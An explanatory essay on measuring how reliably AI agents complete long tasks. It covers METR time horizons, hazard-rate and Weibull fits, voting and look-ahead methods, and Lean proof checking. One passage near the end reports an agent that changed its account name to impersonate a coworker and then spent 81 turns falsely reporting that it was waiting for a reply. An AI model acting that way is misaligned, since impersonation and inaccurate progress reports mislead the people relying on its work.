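The time horizon measures task difficulty, though many people mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. The horizon also doesn't measure output length. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Copying out a 7,500-word document takes a person about three hours, but by the same rule it isn't a long task, because several people could each copy a page. Finding a fault in a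 complex system can be a long task even if the repair is one line of code.

Hours therefore don't convert into tokens at a fixed rate, but long tasks involve a lot of text. A 16-hour job can take tens of millions of tokens. If a model writes only one million of them itself and succeeds half the time, it makes about one fatal, uncorrected error per 1.4 million output tokens. 10,000 tokens is short by comparison, at least for work that an agent can test and repair as it goes.

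### Figures from 2026 and their precision

Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

These estimates are rough, especially the long ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives three reasons. The collection has few very long tasks, the human times for those are more often guesses, and the best models now solve most of the tasks, which makes it hard to find their upper limit. METR (2026) had tried to address this in January by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimating the horizons of 14 models.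 The changes may explain why GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours in Lee's list and 2 hours 17 minutes in one of METR's explanations. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It also reports that no model reached the human standard on work that requires judgment and has no checkable answer.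 The updated collection includes much longer tasks than before, so the 16-hour warning doesn't directly apply to the new results.

A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had questioned whether equal jumps on METR's chart represent equal progress. METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time.

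Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take a person 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for a model. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did. The improvement in prediction was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

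Their method gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the researchers' own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its units are misleading. The longest tasks in these data took about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond that. An increase from a 16-hour horizon to a 40-hour one could therefore be a small or large improvement.

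### Ord's half-life

Ord asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour task that is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. In a 2025 paper, he proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour task would have only a 25% chance of completing two in a row.

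This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a difference within the margin of error. Across the agents Ord examined, the exponential curve fitted roughly as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

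Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents in early 2025 weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. He presented this as a simple starting assumption that more data might overturn.

Human success rates already fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would have left them with a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their rate was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord also noted that METR had pooled people of different abilities. Stronger people account for more of the successes on long tasks, so the combined success rate falls more slowly than an exponential even if each person's hazard is constant.

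### Hamilton's Weibull fit

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption in January with a Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, it gives

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard rises with length if k is above 1, as it does when a part wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, clustering between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and was about 0.37 for people. With these values, the formula gives a human success rate of 22% on 12-hour tasks, consistent with the figure that had puzzled Ord.

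At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time the length doubles. At 0.37, it drops by 35%.

In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have settled the matter, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He put the typical k for agents at about 0.6, the lower end of Hamilton's range.

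More capable models had a lower hazard at every length, but their k was no closer to the human value. Estimates for individual models are noisy, however. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon only average. Its estimated k was instead similar to those of other agents, and he couldn't explain why.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve. Each fitted better for seven of the 14 language models, and METR's fitted slightly better overall. The two curves are almost the same between success rates of about 20% and 80%. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives a 20% chance of success, and so does METR's curve if the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A constant hazard gives 6%.

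### The horizon for 99% success

The choice of curve matters most for people who need high reliability. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon with constant hazard | Horizon with Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 hours | 74 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

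The last row uses 0.5^0.0145 ≈ 0.99. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is therefore 0.0145 × 10 hours, or about 9 minutes. With the Weibull curve, it is 0.0145^(1/0.6) × 10 hours, or about half a minute. Both curves have the same 50% point, so if the Weibull hazard is lower on long tasks, it must be higher on short ones. The Weibull curve therefore gives the same agent a higher success rate at 30 hours and a lower one at 10 minutes than a constant hazard does.

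Ord estimates that METR's log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does, which is about 10 minutes in this example. That is close to the constant-hazard figure, although those two curves differ on long tasks. If k were 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the Weibull figure would be about 5 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible to him in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

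All of these figures come from extrapolating a curve far beyond the data it was fitted to, which can give absurd results. With the human k of 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds, which is too short for any task. The extrapolation for agents may be just as unsound. Testing many short tasks directly would avoid the problem.

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape, the 99% horizon will reach the length of today's 50% horizon in just under two years with a constant hazard, or about three years with the Weibull curve. Ord estimated about four years for a constant hazard when the doubling time was seven months.

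### Falling accuracy within a run

METR's data don't record when a run went wrong. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each row gives the model, the task, the run, whether the run succeeded, and how long the task takes a person. So when Ord and Hamilton estimate the hazard in the eighth hour, they are comparing eight-hour tasks with slightly shorter ones. Hamilton's comment that models "get better over time" is therefore an interpretation, and confirming it would require a different kind of study.

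By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026) found that agents got worse within a run. They took the right step 58% of the time in the first third and 44% in the last third, so their error rate rose by a third, from 42% to 56%.

Average step accuracy over each third of a run doesn't measure the hazard rate, which covers only runs that haven't yet failed. Some late steps are wrong because of an earlier mistake, and self-conditioning could make new mistakes more likely. The last part of a job may also be harder than the first, as when an agent has to make all the pieces of a program work together. The averages can't separate these causes. Most of the wrong steps can't have been fatal. If every wrong step ended the run, an agent with 58% accuracy per step would get through ten steps only 0.4% of the time.

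*Beyond pass@1* (March 2026) found that success fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones. A constant hazard would produce this drop if the very long tasks were only 2.4 times as long as the short ones. With k = 0.6, they would have to be 4.3 times as long. If the difference in length was greater still, as the labels suggest, success fell even more slowly than k = 0.6 predicts. So an agent's steps can get worse during a run even though its success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts.

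### How both patterns can be true

The two findings are compatible because some tasks are much harder for an agent than others that take a person just as long. Suppose the agent always completes half the tasks of every length, and on the other half its hazard rate rises from 50% in the first hour to 80% in the fourth.

| Length of task | Hazard in the last hour of a hard task | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard |
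|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 6% | 53% | 12% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 1.2% | 50.6% | 5% |

The apparent hazard is the share of successes lost with each extra hour, calculated from the overall success rates. It falls from 25% to 5%, although no run in this example becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. The fall occurs because nearly all the remaining successes on long tasks come from the easy half, which loses none as the hours increase. A Weibull curve fitted to the overall rates would have a k well below 1.

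Real results show large differences of this kind. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have had the same result on only 3% of tasks. Across all 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and METR's curve had given the right probabilities.

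Ord anticipated this in a footnote to the 2025 paper by extending the point about pooled people to tasks of unequal difficulty. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found would have a similar effect. If 30-minute tasks are no harder for a model than 2-minute tasks, success hardly falls over a fifteenfold increase in length, and the Weibull curve needs a low k to fit. For older models with horizons in that range, k may reflect which tasks METR happened to collect.

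The same doubt applies to the gap between agents and people, because METR's human results pool specialists from several fields. An analyst would have to compare individual people with individual agents on the same tasks to tell whether people correct their errors better than agents do, as Hamilton suggested.

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task or that it always succeeds on half of them. The difference matters to users because, in the second case, they can get much better than 50% reliability by learning which tasks the agent can do and giving it only those. But METR's curve is based only on how long tasks take humans, which isn't enough to identify the tasks the agent can do.

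### Success on real work inside AI companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the results. Much professional work has none of these features. AI companies have begun to publish records of how agents perform on their researchers' work, which offers a check on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate rose considerably in seven months.

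| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the longer group are about twice as long, so if the hazard were constant, the group's success rate would be the square of the shorter group's. That works out to 5% in March and 21% in October, well below the actual rates. A Weibull curve through the two October rates has a k of about 0.43, lower than Hamilton found for any of the leading models on METR's tasks.

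The type of task seems to explain a good part of this. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If monitoring is more common among the longer tasks, it would raise their success rate even if agents made more mistakes as they went on. Errors in the time estimates also add some noise, since a four-hour task mistaken for a two-hour one lowers the success rate of the shorter group.

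Task lengths are much shorter at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success inside OpenAI, and tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The Weibull curve through OpenAI's October rates gives a similar result, about 10 minutes, if a typical task in the shorter group takes a little under three hours.

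Naam compared these lengths with what METR's trend would suggest for current models, and found the trend 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. METR hadn't measured those models, so the comparison relies on a second extrapolation, which uses a rule of thumb linking time horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The measured 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours in early 2026, or 15 times the OpenAI figure.

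Some of the gap comes from how human working time is measured. METR's contractors are skilled but new to each project, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. A job that OpenAI's researchers regard as 16 minutes of work might then count as more than two hours on METR's scale. Even after a tenfold correction, the trend would still be three to four times too high.

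The rest probably reflects how untidy real work is. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Kwa reported in the METR note that horizons were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

The research group Epoch AI has tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is a stricter test than whether a program runs, and work that falls short of it can still save an employee time.

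### Whether 50% success is enough

Critics object that a 50% success threshold has little to do with reliability. When METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, many people took it as a sign that the best models could do 16 hours of human work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that generative AI's main problem has been reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address at all. He pointed out that the estimate at 80% success was much lower and that nobody had data for 95% or 99%.

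METR largely accepts the point about what its number means. Kwa wrote that a model's 50% horizon doesn't mean people can hand it every task shorter than that, and that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate. Measuring 99% would require far more short tasks and almost no scoring mistakes, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear incapable of reaching 99%.

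METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate. But horizons can grow at the same rate and still differ greatly in length. In Ord's 2025 figures, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was only a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. METR gets both horizons from one fitted curve, so their similar growth is weaker evidence about the 99% horizon than two separate measurements would be.

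Users need more reliability when failures do more harm or are harder to notice. An agent that finds a correct proof in half of its attempts is very useful if a proof checker rejects the others, but the same success rate is dangerous in legal advice if the client can't tell sound advice from unsound.

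## What checking, splitting and retrying do to the error rate

A system can be reliable over lengths at which its model alone would almost certainly fail. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in November 2025 using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning tokens. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, whereas the accuracy of the models in the Apple study had collapsed at about eight disks. MAKER used the model without retraining it, requested one move per call, and chose each move by a vote among several calls.

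### Voting on every step

Each prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model replies with a move and the resulting position. An ordinary program then copies the winning position into the next prompt. Each prompt omits the earlier history, so the model has no record of past mistakes to imitate.

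The program samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. MAKER used a lead of three, so the first three answers settle a move if they agree, and otherwise the program samples more. It discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, even if the intended move is clear, because the researchers had noticed that such answers often came from reasoning that had gone wrong. Short answers were wrong about 1 time in 1,000, and answers longer than about 700 tokens roughly 1 time in 10.

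To work out how much voting helps, suppose that each call is right with probability p, and that all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any series of votes that the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer wins the swapped series, which has k more wrong votes than right ones, so it is less probable by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. Every series has a counterpart like this, which gives

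P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99% accuracy, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 for a single call. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds to 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1, so a step fails about once in a million.

| Lead required | Calls per step | Chance that a step fails | All 10,000 steps correct | All 1,048,575 moves correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 | 1% | about 10^(−44) | practically zero |
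| 2 | 2.04 | 0.01% | 36% | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 0.0001% | 99% | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.000001% | 99.99% | 99% |

Raising the lead by one adds about one call per step and allows a task 99 times as long at the same chance of success, so the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The chance of success still decays exponentially with length, as in LeCun's formula, but voting makes e so small that the decay hardly matters.

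At 99% accuracy per move, a lead of three would have given MAKER about one chance in three of finishing the puzzle. GPT-4.1 mini made about one error per 1,000 moves, which raises the calculated chance to 99.9%. The run took at least 3.1 million calls. If every answer had been 256 tokens long, like the shortest example in the paper, the model would have written about 800 million tokens in total. But no answer that counted was longer than 750 tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would do if it wrote 10,000 tokens without a break.

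Splitting the task this finely makes the voting affordable. If each call made 100 moves, the votes would be for whole lists of moves, and one wrong move would make a list useless. By the researchers' formula, making m moves per call multiplies the cost per move by 1/p^(m−1), where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, the cost per move is 2.7 times as high with 100 moves per call and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000.

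### When the votes share a mistake

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. This was nearly true for the Tower of Hanoi. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected from independent errors. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors, and the researchers think this mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

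One move, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk. It then put disk 13 on that peg, on top of the smaller disk 2. The right answer won, but it would probably have lost if the misreading had been more common. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some step and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and raising the lead to ten reduces that to 2%. If the model is guessing between two options, as in the two-armed star graphs, voting picks the right one 50% of the time, however many votes are taken.

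MAKER also depended on people to divide the task into steps and supply the strategy. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini propose ways to split each problem and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem they tried and about 95% of the six-digit ones. A multiplication problem has one right answer, so a program can count identical replies. Good versions of a paragraph or a piece of code would all be different, so voting on them requires a way to judge whether two answers are equivalent. The researchers suggest using a language model for this, which would introduce its own errors.

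### Hard steps and look-ahead

*LEAD* (March 2026) tested single-step calls on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that suits them less well. A row of 2n + 1 cells holds n red pieces, an empty cell and n blue pieces, and the player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. That is far fewer than a million, but voting failed completely at that size when OpenAI's o4-mini made the moves.

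o4-mini was almost never wrong on most moves, but from n = 12 upwards it was wrong more than half the time on a few. Its most common mistake was to leave out one red piece from a long row of identical red pieces when it wrote out the new position. This mistake is easier to avoid in Tower of Hanoi, where the disks are numbered. Length alone didn't determine the outcome. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with n = 16 but none with n = 15, which included a step that was hard for it.

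A system made of isolated steps can't repair such an error, because the next call receives the faulty position as if it were correct and has no record of the previous call. In terms of the recovery models, the recovery rate is zero by design, so the system's reliability depends entirely on keeping the error rate low at every step.

LEAD keeps the isolated calls for easy moves but has the model write out several moves at a time for hard ones. It asks for the next move n times and accepts the answer if all n agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD discards any sequence that conflicts with a move it has already accepted, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest, again requiring a lead of three.

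| Pieces of each colour | Moves | Isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The table gives o4-mini's success rates over 50 runs. Starting earlier helps because a step that is hard for a model to write first can be easy once it has written the steps before it. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move at n = 15 right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Combining sequences with different starting points was the most important part of the method. Without it, o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 fell from 76% to zero, whereas it fell to 28% when the sequences stopped at the move in question instead of looking ahead.

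The model can revise its answer if it finds a contradiction within an eight-move sequence, but LEAD never takes back a move it has accepted. If all the answers agree on a wrong move, LEAD accepts it. This happened often enough in the largest puzzles that the researchers raised the number of initial answers to 70 for GPT-5.2 at n = 17. LEAD also uses more tokens than plain voting. At n = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD (36,000 per move), compared with 1.5 million per solution with plain voting.

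The hard steps differed greatly between models, so a vote among several different models might avoid some shared mistakes with less computation. The LEAD experiments did not test this.

### Training a model to erase its own text

Voting and look-ahead leave the model unchanged. In *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using E³RL, a method that changes how a model generates so that a bad passage can be removed before it continues. E³RL divides an 8,192-token answer into eight segments of 1,024 tokens. After each segment, it calculates an uncertainty score from the average entropy of the model's predictions, the highest entropy, and how sharply entropy jumps from token to token. If the score is high compared with other attempts at the same problem, the system deletes the segment and the model writes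 it again. This can happen up to five times, and the threshold rises with each attempt so that the model doesn't get stuck. Reinforcement learning then rewards the segments that the system kept.

On the 2024 AIME, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5% over 32 attempts, compared with 53.8% for the best of four other reinforcement-learning methods. On the 2026 AIME, the difference was only half a percentage point. Allowing five deletions instead of one raised the 2024 score from 54.3% to 57.5%. Segment length mattered about as much. Segments of 512 tokens gave 58.3%, while 256 and 4,096 gave about 54%. Very short segments may break up a line of reasoning, and long ones leave an error in place for thousands of tokens before the system can act.

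Much of the gain seems to come from the choice of what to delete. When the researchers removed average entropy from the score, the smaller model's result on the 2024 AIME fell from 50.6% to 44.5%, about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

But uncertainty is an imperfect sign of error. Li and colleagues found higher entropy in story passages that contained contradictions, but a model that confidently misremembers a theorem will have low entropy and keep its mistake. The method may also delete a sound but unusual step. The benchmark scores don't show how many of the deleted segments were wrong, and all the tests were in mathematics.

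### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows, regardless of the model's confidence or agreement between answers. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking and rejects any step that doesn't follow, however plausible it looks.

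On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, fill 175,187 files and took about six weeks of work. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day.

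Claude can't have written this as one unbroken output. Even at one token per line, 17 million lines would be more than 130 times the longest output that Anthropic lists for a current model. Not every line had to be right the first time, either. The files average 97 lines. Suppose a model gets half of such files right on each attempt, and a checker rejects the rest. The model then needs two attempts per file on average, so it writes twice as much as it would if it made no errors. Without the checker, its chance of getting all 175,187 files right would be effectively zero. To have an even chance, it could make only about one uncorrected error in 25 million lines.

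The example shows how reliable generation and checking are together. It doesn't show how often Claude makes mistakes, because the library contains only attempts that passed the check, and nobody has published a count of the rejected ones. It doesn't refute LeCun's claim about unaided generation, but it shows that the claim puts no practical limit on the length of a proof.

A checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful, so a system could keep proving true but useless lemmas forever. By the end of September 2026, an internal Anthropic model had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, explains that the proof followed a human exposition from 1995, so the overall plan was available in advance. The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof, so Alpöge and Claude also had to find the route. Checking made it safe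 for them to try routes that might fail, but they needed another source of good ones.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A claim that a proof "was checked in Lean" must itself be verified. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Xena warns that AI-written code requires several tests before anyone relies on it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports on four such tests: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

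No checker can settle the first of these, because a computer can also verify a proof of the wrong theorem. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in Mathlib.

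Checkers can also have bugs, and Lean's kernel had already had one that could let through an invalid proof. The community therefore ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on an exported copy of the proof that no code in the original files could interfere with. This is another form of voting, but there is much better reason to expect independent errors from these checkers than from several samples of one language model. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

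About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Three of the others have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena. Three retractions among roughly 400 papers don't establish an error rate, because more mistakes may be found, and nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of the papers with code. But a wrong sign can ruin a long argument, and a checker catches that kind of mistake.

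### Checkers that let mistakes through

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A test suite runs a program on only some inputs, and a language model reviewing a report will miss some errors. Suppose a 10,000-token text consists of 100 steps, and the model writing it gets each one right 90% of the time. A checker accepts every correct step but also accepts some wrong ones, and the model tries again after each rejection.

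| Wrong steps that the checker accepts | Errors among accepted steps | All 100 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| All (no checker) | 10% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 89% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

A checker that catches nine errors in ten makes success about 12,000 times more likely, but the text still fails two times out of three. Retrying works less well on hard steps. If the model is right only 1% of the time and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. The more attempts a system makes, the more likely an imperfect checker is to accept a wrong answer.

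People disagree about how far success in mathematics will carry over to other work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability won't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, since a wedding plan can't be definitely tested before the wedding. How far the success carries over depends mainly on how much valuable work people can make testable.

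Even without a formal checker, agents often have some evidence that they have gone wrong, but they may not use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where a file was. It changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

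Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and none of the responses removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed.

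Retrying from a saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

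## How to measure the length of reliable generation

With voting, GPT-4.1 mini completed more than a million moves, but at its measured error rate it would probably have failed within the first thousand without voting. A claim about a model's reliable length is therefore hard to interpret without the test conditions. Evaluators have to choose a unit of length, a definition of success and a threshold, and decide whether to allow reasoning, tools and retries.

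### What to count

Evaluators should measure length by what the task requires, because failures make a run longer. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. If evaluators plotted success against the number of operations in each run, length would appear to cause failures even where the failures had made the run longer. To study reliability at 10,000 tokens, they could choose tasks whose correct output is about that long and divide each output into steps they can score.

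Human working time lets us compare very different jobs, but it only loosely indicates how much an agent has to do. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours, and estimated the number of tool calls separately. Between the shortest and longest groups, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing, so a single curve of score against human time would not describe either kind of task accurately.

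Success can mean that every item is right, that the final result is right, or that the agent has repaired any damage it did. An agent that deletes a file, restores it and finishes the job meets the second and third standards but not the first. If it finishes the job without restoring the file, it meets only the second. A payroll file should be judged by the first standard, but a proof can be judged by the second, because earlier failed attempts don't matter if a checker accepts the final proof.

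Retries can change the score as much as a better model would. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. One agent fixed 34.4% of the bugs in an average run. It fixed 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% applies if a checker can pick out the successful attempt, and the 15.5% if the user needs the agent to work every time.

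### Why short tests cannot certify long runs

Suppose a model completes 1,000 separate steps without an error. If its true error rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)^1000, which falls to 5% when e is about 0.3%. The test therefore rules out only error rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At an error rate of 0.3%, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error is about 10^(−13).

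Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 trials without a failure to have less than a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a system that fails 1% of the time. Showing 99% success on 10,000-token generations with the same risk of error therefore takes 299 such generations without a failure.

| Success rate to show with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
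|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Evaluators should fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep adding runs until the result passes, the risk of a false certificate is higher than 5%. The number of runs needed also rises quickly with the number of failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, and 306 with ten.

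Testing steps separately doesn't reduce the work, because showing 99% success over 10,000 steps would still take about 3 million error-free steps, as many as in 299 full runs. Evaluators would also have to assume that step 9,000 is as easy as step 1. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of passing the next n tasks, assuming independent outcomes. This assumption suits a model that starts afresh on each task, but a model generating a long output doesn't start afresh at each step.

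At 10,000 tokens each, 299 runs need only about 3 million output tokens, less than half the number LEAD used to solve one puzzle with 13 pieces of each colour. Finding 299 different tasks and grading the outputs accurately is harder, and running one task 299 times could establish reliability only on that task. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

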